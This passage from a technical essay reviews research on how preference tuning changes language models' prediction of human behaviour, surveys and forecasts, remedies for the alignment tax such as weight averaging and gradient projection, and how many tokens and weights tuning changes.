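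Base models may also be better at picking up patterns from the history. Someone who has betrayed their opponent five times in a row will probably do it again, and pretraining rewards a model for noticing this kind of repetition. This would explain why the base models' lead appeared only after round one. The explanation fits bargaining less well because a player's earlier decisions are all rejections, since accepting an offer ends the game. Comparing the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that players repeat their last choice, would show how much of the lead comes from repetition.

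### What the filters and correlations leave uncertain

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues filtered out about half. They dropped a comparison if either model gave the permitted decisions less than 80% of its probability on average, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, base models won by 380 to 100, a ratio of 3.8 to 1 instead of 9.7 to 1. The comparisons aren't independent, since 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models.

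The results in simpler settings are less secure. The correlations for one-shot games in the paper's appendix all lie between −0.13 and 0.16. None would pass the 0.3 filter, so the win count seems to come from a different calculation. For lotteries, whether the base or tuned model does better depends on the model family. Tuning raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.72 for Qwen2 72B, and the base model was ahead in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs.

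Correlation also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Suppose people accept the first two of four offers and reject the last two. One model predicts acceptance with probabilities of 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.48, and another with 0.95, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.05. The first model has a correlation of 1 and the second 0.76. But the second has a lower average log loss, at 0.34 nats against 0.65. A base model could therefore have the higher correlation while assigning less probability to what people did.

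### Predicting survey answers

Opinion surveys can test a model's probabilities more directly, because many people answer the same question. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or college graduates, would answer multiple-choice questions.

They trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center to minimise the forward KL from each group's answers to the model's predictions. This has the same aim as next-token training, but the target is the true distribution of answers. They then tested the models on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

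The table shows the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual answers. This distance measures how much probability would have to move along the scale of answers, and how far, to make the two match. A lower distance means a better prediction.

| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
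| Llama 2 7B base, after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B base | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B base, after survey training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before survey training, the base model Llama 2 7B barely beat a uniform guess. Llama 2 7B Chat did even worse because it put a high probability on one particular option, such as "A". Survey training greatly improved the chat model, but on the General Social Survey it was still significantly worse than the base model with the same training.

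In this test, training on survey data restored much of the accuracy, but not all of it. The comparison covers only one small model. Suh and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so more extensive training might have closed the gap.

The results also show that picking the most popular answer is a different skill from predicting the distribution of answers. A model trained only on each group's most common answer did worse than models trained on how often people gave each answer. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that relies on an instruction-tuned model for its final predictions, picked the wrong top answer less often than ordinary prompting did on the Pew questions (55.6% of the time versus 72.7%), but its distance from the human distribution was 0.285, far worse than a uniform guess.

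### Knowing facts about populations

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* seems to point the other way, because tuned models did at least as well as base models overall. The benchmark compared the two on 94 tasks about how common things like diabetes, cocaine use and home ownership are among particular groups of Americans. Tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks. It lowered the score on fewer, including some for DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models.

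The scoring may hide some losses, however. For each task, the score is roughly

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − model's error / baseline's error)

where the baseline is the better of a 50–50 guess and a prediction that everyone gives the more common answer. If the baseline's error is 0.4, a base model with an error of 0.5 and a tuned model with an error of 0.8 both score zero. A base model that starts at zero can only stay level or improve. Scores were so low that this matters, since simply giving the national average for every group would have scored 46 out of 100, more than any of the models.

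The models also did better when the researchers asked them to state a probability as a percentage range than when the researchers took it from the probabilities of their answers about a person in the group. The best scores on the 94 tasks were 33 and 17, respectively. Answer probabilities may therefore understate how much information a model has about a population.

Further training helped much less than it did for Suh and colleagues. The benchmark's researchers fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 2,500 short stories for each of two health surveys, but saw no consistent improvement. Each story described one respondent, and together the stories reflected the true frequencies. Suh and colleagues trained on about 70,000 sets of survey answers in the same format as the test, and gave the frequencies directly instead of leaving the model to infer them from examples. Either difference could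 explain why their training worked better.

### Forecasting growth that stops

*Is Capability a Liability?* found that tuning made forecasts much worse in a task that doesn't involve individual choices. Base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 received the first 60 numbers of simulated epidemics, in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health intervention makes them fall. The models continued each series ten times, and the researchers scored the spread of forecasts against the outcome. When all ten forecasts agree, the score is the absolute error. Series with linear growth and no crash served as a control.

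| Series and steps ahead | Model size | Median error, base | Median error, tuned | Share of series with at least 10 times the error after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 16 | 70B | 1,300 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Epidemic, 16 | 405B | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0% |
| Epidemic, 210 | 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemic, 210 | 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Linear, 210 | 70B | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Linear, 210 | 405B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

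Tuning did little harm to short forecasts or forecasts of linear growth, but it made many long epidemic forecasts far too high. In a wider comparison of 29 models, more capable models also tended to raise the top of their forecast range to follow the growth, without changing the bottom much.

The models could often recognise that growth might stop. When asked directly about 12 historical hyperinflations, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still extrapolated the trend, giving a median forecast about seven million times too high.

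The comparison between base and tuned models covers only one model family and can't separate the effect of preference training from the rest of post-training. The epidemics were synthetic, so the results are evidence about predicting uncertain events in general rather than human behaviour.

### What could explain all of these results?

The simplest explanation is that a tuned model puts most of its probability on the answer that looks best, whereas a base model spreads its probability more widely. Concentrating probability improves predictions when most people choose the obvious option, as they may in one-shot games and lotteries, but worsens them when people disagree, as in surveys, or when the obvious trend breaks, as in the epidemics. The questions in the population benchmark are about facts, so a tuned model's skill at answering questions can make up for some of the accuracy it loses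 by concentrating its probability too much.

Overconfidence explains the epidemic forecasts better than a normative bias does, since raters have no obvious reason to approve of runaway growth. But overconfidence alone can't easily explain why the tuned Llama 3 70B predicted acceptance where people refused. Tuning must also have changed which choice the model gave the higher probability, and a normative bias could explain that change.

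No study has tested this combined explanation. Researchers could test it by asking tuned models what percentage of people would accept each offer in the bargaining game, then comparing the answers with the probabilities the models give to "accept". If the percentages were accurate and the probabilities were not, the models would still contain accurate information about how people behave, and tuning would mainly have changed how they respond.

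## Can the cost be avoided?

Developers can avoid much of the drop in benchmark scores, often while keeping most of the reward. It is unclear whether they can also avoid the decline in next-token prediction, mainly because studies of remedies rarely measure it.

Remedies also help show what causes the loss. If a simple change to training removes a loss without lowering the reward, the loss came from the training method, not from a conflict between the objectives. A failed remedy is weaker evidence of a conflict, since a better remedy may exist.

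### Trade-offs and real improvements

Suppose a developer trains four models with different settings:

| Model | Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 57 |
| C | 2 | 52 |
| D | 3 | 50 |

B is a better choice than C because it earns the same reward and has a higher score. A, B and D form the Pareto front, meaning that none of the four models beats any of them on one measure without doing worse on the other. Switching from D to B trades some reward for a score seven points higher. A new method that reached a reward of 3 and a score of 60 would move the front and show that D's loss was avoidable.

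Comparing one model from each method can be misleading, since the two models may be different points on the same Pareto front. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with varied settings and compared the methods' fronts, but studies of remedies often report only a few settings.

### Mixing in pretraining text

The oldest remedy adds ordinary next-token training to RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues trained the final InstructGPT models to maximise

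E[r(x, y) − β log(policy(y | x) / SFT(y | x))] + γ E_pretraining[log policy(x)]

The first average is over the policy's answers to prompts, as in ordinary RLHF. The second is over passages from the pretraining data, and γ sets its weight.

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting γ to 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD v2 and DROP, two of the reading tests where RLHF had lowered scores. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but a value of 27.8 reduced it only slightly and seemed to work for all three model sizes. Human ratings barely depended on the exact value.

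With γ set to zero, raising β instead never fully restored the model's performance on either test, even at β = 2, a hundred times the default. The model's reward also dropped sharply. The reference in this experiment was the original GPT-3, so the failure can't be explained by the penalty tying the policy to an SFT model that had already lost ability.

The remedies might differ because they act on different directions of KL. Raising the likelihood of pretraining text lowers the forward KL from that text to the policy, whereas the penalty limits the reverse KL on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. Suppose RLHF lowers the probability of the next word in a news report from 0.3 to 0.03. The loss on that word rises by 2.3 nats. The pretraining term includes this increase directly, but the penalty doesn't because the policy never has to continue a news report during RLHF.

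Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the pretraining data is critical. But their comparison changed both the direction of KL and the kind of text, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Penalising reverse KL on continuations of web pages would help separate the two effects.

The penalty was still useful for its original purpose. Even with pretraining text mixed in, people rated the model's answers poorly when β was 0 or 2, and highest when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

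The table gives scores for the 175B models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Examples | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
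| French to English (BLEU) | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The final model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, translation and, without examples, SQuAD v2. The largest remaining gap was on DROP without examples, where the SFT model scored only 15.8. The SFT model matched GPT-3 on DROP when given examples, so much of this gap may come from answers in the wrong format.

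The mix lowered the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, from 75% to 69% for the 175B model and from 52% to 29% for the 1.3B model. Web text contains many popular falsehoods, and the pretraining term rewards a model for predicting them, which could explain the drop. The mix also doubled the training time, but training the 175B model with it still took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

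Longer training also weakened the protection. When the team doubled the usual length of RLHF for the 1.3B model, its scores on DROP and SQuAD v2 started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below by the end.

### Averaging the weights

Many developers can't mix in pretraining text because they don't have the original data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared remedies that don't need that data. They mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, which they first trained on example conversations and then on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. For most experiments, they used rejection sampling instead of the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one a reward model scored highest.

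Forgetting increased as the reward rose. Reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse during training, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

The most effective simple remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

If RLHF changes a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, for example, an α of 0.2 gives 0.22. Varying α between 0 and 1 produces a range of models without further training. For a given reward, these models kept more of their benchmark scores than models produced by nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Averaging also did much better than KL penalties of three different strengths.

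The comparison with mixing in pretraining text was less one-sided. Averaging did better on common sense and translation but worse on reading comprehension, which Ouyang and colleagues had used to tune the mixing method. The added text was well under 1% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so Lin and colleagues suggest it may have contained too little material for some abilities.

In their most informative experiment, Lin and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in the first 8 of the model's 26 layers and left the rest as they were after RLHF. The benchmark scores and the reward both improved. The original RLHF model was therefore not on the Pareto front, and part of its drop in benchmark scores had brought no gain in reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers represent basic features, such as the meanings of words, which are useful for every task. The two versions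 of a layer may rely on somewhat different features, which are less likely to fail together.

They then developed a version that divides the network into three blocks, each with its own α. Keeping the average α fixed, it chooses the three values that give the highest likelihood to high-reward answers from the RLHF model. They tested it on Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO:

| Measure | Original | Averaged by block |
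|---|---|---|
| Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Common sense (accuracy) | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.6 | 37.2 |

Every score rose, but the gains were small, and the difference in win rate could be noise. The average α was 0.2, so the formula keeps only a fifth of the change DPO made. If the answers are as good as before, most of that change was unnecessary. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the tax but doesn't eliminate it.

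### Merging at every step

One-off averaging can give up some of what people liked about the tuned model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, argue that this is to be expected, because a model halfway between two others will usually have abilities halfway between theirs. Their method instead merges at every step of preference training:

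new weights = old weights + (1 − α) × F(usual update) + α × F(SFT weights − base weights)

F keeps a random selection of the numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each step therefore includes a push in the direction that SFT moved the base model. The push has to be tiny. In one test, the benchmark average was highest when α was 0.0000005.

The table shows the average over seven categories of benchmark and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge.

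| Model | Measure | Before DPO | DPO | DPO, then one-off averaging | DPO with merging at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | Benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | AlpacaEval | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 10.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
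| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | 22.9 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 25.7 |

One-off averaging eliminated the gain in preference scores for both Qwen models, but not for Llama. Merging at every step kept or improved both measures for all three models.

But ordinary DPO left the benchmark average unchanged for the smallest model and raised it slightly for the other two, so there was no average loss to repair. Some categories did fall, such as reading comprehension for the smallest model. About 70% of the method's benchmark gain for Llama came from one category, code-switching, which concerns answers that drift unexpectedly from one language into another.

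The method also uses the SFT model as its anchor, and its extra push moves the model away from the base model. It may preserve what the model learned in SFT, but there is no particular reason to expect it to restore the model's ability to predict web text.

### Protecting chosen abilities

Another approach is to remove the part of each update that would harm other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this for safety training:

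1. Take two small sets of general examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with no more than 200 examples in each.
2. For each set, compute the gradient of the model's loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the safety loss, and subtract any part of it that lies along the gradients from step 2.
4. Update the model with what remains, and recompute the general gradients every few steps.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights. If the gradient on general data is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4), the method updates the model with (0, 4). A small step in that direction leaves the general loss almost unchanged. It still improves safety, but only 64% as much as the full update (3, 4) would at the same learning rate, because the dot product with the safety gradient is 16 rather than 25.

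They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be safer, using SFT and then DPO. In the table, StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, SimpleQA tests recall of hard facts, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
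| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Gradient projection almost entirely prevented the 12-point loss on IFEval while keeping nearly all of the gain in safety. Mixing in general data and averaging both lowered safety a lot. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, projection raised IFEval only from 43.3 to 57.7, well below the starting 67.3, and lowered the WildChat safety score from 59.4 to 45.8.

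The paper's headline figure for Qwen, an average gain of 42.7% instead of 34.0%, is less informative. It averages percentage changes from the starting model over ten benchmarks, so SimpleQA's rise from 0.5 to 3.0 accounts for about 86% of the improvement.

The method protects only what its reference examples represent. In tests with DPO alone, using only the helpfulness examples left the SimpleQA score at 1.9, while using both sets raised it to 3.4. A developer could presumably protect next-token prediction directly by using web text as the reference data, but this study did not test that.

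*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts the training signal instead. It adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, which makes the model refuse every request, and uses this altered model as a teacher. It then finds 50 tokens that the vector consistently makes more likely, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The original model writes its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for those 50 tokens only.

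| Model | Harmful answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The average score on five benchmarks of general ability hardly changed. Restricting the loss to part of the vocabulary seems to have helped. Llama 3 8B averaged 45.5 on a mathematics test and a coding test with the restricted loss, but 43.2 when the researchers applied the loss to the whole vocabulary.

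However, the models were already quite safe, and the Llama models in particular changed little, so a small cost is not surprising. A poor choice of tokens can also make a model less safe. When the researchers chose tokens for Llama 3 8B using the original model's answers instead of the teacher's, they got mostly line breaks, and training raised the model's rate of harmful answers on one test from 1% to 75%.

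These two studies suggest that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests while losing little of its other abilities. That makes sense because refusing is a narrow behaviour. General preference training changes the length, tone and content of almost every answer, and a list of 50 tokens couldn't capture all those changes. Both studies started with instruction-tuned models, so they can't show whether similar methods would have prevented the losses from earlier tuning.

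### Learning from the model's own answers

Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT suggests another remedy, which is to train a model on text it has written itself. Researchers call this on-policy training. For a given prompt, the two losses are

SFT: −E_examples[log policy(y)]

reinforcement learning: −E_policy[A(y) × log policy(y)]

where A(y) is positive for answers that score better than average and negative for those that score worse.

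On-policy training might change a model less than SFT does. Suppose a model gives answers X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only Y and Z are correct. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers, so it can shift probability from X to Y and Z while keeping the ratio between Y and Z the same. With 1% left on X, the result is (0.01, 0.594, 0.396). SFT on examples that all happen to be Z might instead produce (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Both models are right 99% of the time, but the forward KL from the original model is 1.61 nats for the first and 2.66 for the second.

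Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested algorithms with each combination of these two features. Models trained on their own answers retained more old knowledge, including one that learned only from its successes. This contradicts another team's suggestion that the better retention comes from negative examples.

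On-policy training doesn't always preserve the proportions between good answers. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2, nearly every ordinary run settled on one number, even though both earned the same reward. On-policy training tends to make small changes, but chance and long training can overcome that tendency.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that RLHF will be harmless. InstructGPT was trained this way, and its scores on reading tests fell a great deal. Rejection sampling also trains a model on its own answers, and Lin and colleagues saw reading comprehension and translation get steadily worse with it. One difference from Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments is the reward. They rewarded success at a task, which a model can often achieve by favouring some of the answers it already gives. A reward for answers that people like can keep rising as the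 model changes its style further, so training may move the model much further from where it started.

### Using preferences from the start

Developers can also apply preferences during pretraining, which leaves less for later training to change. The simplest way is to filter out unwanted documents. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ngo and others, who removed documents likely to lead to harmful phrases. Their models wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at language modelling. Ouyang and colleagues also cite evidence that reducing toxicity can make a model worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because toxic language and mentions of those groups often occur together in the training data.

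Filtering changes the target distribution, so some loss of likelihood is unavoidable if the test text includes the kind of document the developer removed. Korbak and his colleagues instead trained models on text labelled with a preference score, which avoids this loss in principle because the model still learns from every document.

Leaving out the label raises the loss only slightly, as it does when a model isn't told whether it is reading a chat. If 90% of documents are labeled good and 10% bad, leaving out the label adds at most 0.11 nats to the total loss on a good document and 2.3 nats on a bad one. For a 1,000-token document, that is about 0.0001 or 0.0023 nats per token.

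Labelling applies the argument from separate contexts, so the model again needs enough capacity for both distributions. Labelling also requires a score that makes sense for ordinary documents. A program can rate a web page for offensiveness, but it is much less clear how to rate one for helpfulness, because most web pages are not answers to anyone's request. Labels could reduce how much preference training a model needs, but they probably can't replace it.

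### What the remedies have not been shown to restore

No remedy discussed here has been shown to bring a preference-tuned model's loss on human writing back to its base model's level. Most of the studies didn't measure this loss. Lin and colleagues tested question answering, reading and translation, while the studies of online merging, gradient projection and SafeSteer used collections of benchmarks. All four used a model that had already been through SFT or further tuning as the baseline, so they left out any damage from earlier stages. Their main results don't cover calibration or the prediction of human behaviour either.

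Ouyang and colleagues tracked the loss on pretraining text while they trained InstructGPT. This loss often rose during training when they used four times as much pretraining data as reinforcement learning data. They settled on eight times as much to balance training speed against this loss. But they don't give the final loss or compare it with GPT-3's, so we can't tell how much of GPT-3's predictive ability the added pretraining data preserved.

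Their tests for social bias offer some indirect evidence. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs contain pairs of nearly identical sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's gender. The researchers calculated the relative probability each model gave to the two sentences, then the entropy of that split. An entropy of 1 bit means both sentences are equally likely, and 0 means one gets all the probability. The table shows the average entropy for the 175B models, with the sentences alone and after an instruction to be respectful.

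| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | None | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender | Respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs | None | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

Without an instruction, SFT and ordinary RLHF made the model more certain than GPT-3, while the version with the pretraining mix was almost exactly as uncertain. The smaller models show the same pattern. With the instruction, the mixed version was still more certain than GPT-3. We would expect this if the mixed version had learned to treat plain text roughly as its base model did and to behave differently when given an instruction.

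Two models with equal entropy may not predict text equally well, since they can be equally uncertain on average while favouring different sentences. Any developer that still has the intermediate versions of a model could test prediction directly at little expense. It could train the same base model with and without each remedy, then compare the loss on new human writing at several levels of reward. The comparison would show how much worse prediction gets for a given gain in reward, and whether the best remedies prevent nearly all of that decline.

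## Does training replace one aim with another?

Preference training doesn't simply replace "predict the next token" with "please the rater". The two objectives overlap too much for that, and a training objective doesn't automatically become a goal the model pursues.

### The losses in a current recipe

OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good test of the popular picture because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the recipe for OLMo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers:

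| Stage | Training text | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents | Predicting the next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code and questions | Predicting the next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, including many long papers | Predicting the next token |
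| SFT | About 2.3 million example answers, mostly from other models | Predicting the next token of the answer |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs of answers | Favouring the better answer of each pair |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers to about 105,000 prompts | Passing checks, or a high score from a model acting as judge |

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the later stages for an older and smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, and lists similar losses. Midtraining uses cross-entropy, and SFT uses cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens. A length-adjusted form of DPO follows, and then reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty.

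The first four stages of OLMo 3's training all use next-token prediction and differ only in the choice of text. Midtraining also makes the distinction between a base model and an assistant less clear, because the developers deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. By the end of that stage, the base model has already been trained to predict what an assistant would write.

OLMo 3's DPO stage involves no human raters. For each prompt, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually answers better. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning had made OLMo 3 worse, but the same kind of text became useful again when training contrasted it with worse answers.

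In the last stage, programs check answers to mathematics problems, run tests on code and verify that an answer meets the constraints in the prompt. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts, Qwen3 32B scores each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes after comparing it with a reference answer. The developers left out the KL penalty, so the reading of RLHF as a Bayesian update doesn't strictly apply to this stage.

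Human taste may still reach OLMo 3 indirectly, since the Qwen models have presumably had preference training of their own. But "please the rater" is a poor description of a reward that mostly depends on passing tests. The scores of the 32B model after each stage also fit that description badly:

| Test | SFT | DPO | 750 steps of RL | 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
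| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares chat answers, is the closest of these tests to a measure of pleasing a rater. DPO raised that score by 9.5 points. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, then erased the gain while scores for mathematics and precise instructions kept rising. The drop is much larger than the usual variation between runs, which is a little over one point. This result would be surprising if the final stage had given the model a general aim of pleasing raters.

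### Rewarding a model for predicting text

Reinforcement learning can also reward prediction. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) split ordinary documents into sentences and asked a model to reason about what would come next, then write the next sentence. A second model compared the model's sentence with the real one and gave a reward of 1 if the meaning matched and 0 if it didn't. In a variant, the model saw the text on both sides of a missing sentence and had to fill the gap.

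One experiment started with Qwen3-4B-Base and used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to follow instructions. Training on the prediction task then raised its score on the GPQA science questions from 31.3 to 39.4, and its AIME 2024 score from 20.6% to 27.2%. After a further round of ordinary training on mathematics problems with checkable answers, the model trained on prediction was still slightly ahead, at 29.9% against 27.6%. The comparison model was not trained on the extra text, which included selected mathematics questions, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

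This objective rewards predicting human text, but like other rewards it favours a model that always gives the most likely answer over one that matches the true frequencies. A model trained only to predict text could therefore still assign lower likelihood to human text than it did before, because the scoring method matters as well as the task.

The two kinds of training also work in similar ways. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe reinforcement learning as guess and check. The model writes some answers, then trains on them with a next-token loss weighted by each answer's reward.

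In one toy experiment, a small transformer had to say whether a list of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked through the list one bit at a time before giving the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. Next-token training taught the model to do the calculation correctly, but also to match the proportions in the data, so it wrote out the calculation only a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. When it always took the most likely token, it gave only the answer and did no better than chance, even after about ten million examples. A short run of reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers brought its accuracy to 100%.

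The change was quick because long answers, in which the model works through the problem, are always right, while short answers, which are guesses, are right half the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, the ratio of long to short answers doubles each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then to 4:3. After two rounds, the model works through the problem more often than it guesses.

In this case, next-token training had already taught the behaviour, and the reward made it more common. The experiment was designed to allow this, since the data contained correct long answers from the start. But Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B when they trained it on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

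### How many tokens change?

Changing the objective does not necessarily change the model much. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model wrote next.

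The base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words that expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models mostly agreed on words that carried the facts of an answer, and they differed less as an answer went on.

Lin and colleagues took this as strong evidence that tuning mainly teaches a model to write in the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. They also found that a base model could match or even outperform some tuned models when given a fixed prompt with three carefully written example answers.

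This agreement overstates how similarly the two models would write on their own, because at each position the base model is given everything the chat model has written so far, including the polite opening that established the style. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the models would write the same first 20 tokens only 0.6% of the time. The differences also come early, so one of them can determine the content of the rest of the answer. An answer that starts with "Sorry" will probably be a refusal, and the base model will then correctly predict most of the words in it.

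Comparing rankings also ignores the probabilities behind them. If a base model gives its top token a probability of 0.4 and the tuned model gives the same token 0.99, this counts as perfect agreement. Like reverse KL, the comparison covers only text that the tuned model writes, so it can't show whether the model has become worse at predicting human writing. A tuned model can therefore agree closely with its base model and still have the higher perplexity and repeated passages that other studies found in Llama 2 Chat.

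### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT.

The changes were scattered across nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model, with test scores as good or better.

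Much of this apparent stability comes from rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each training step computes a change for about 99% of the weights, but about 99% of the stored values stay the same because the changes are too small to survive rounding. A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes, and a typical step in their experiments moves it by about 0.000003. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

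Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning already tends to avoid the weights that dominate the structure of the pretrained network, and that rounding only makes this bias easier to see. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues, so the changes would look sparser after a short run than after a long one.

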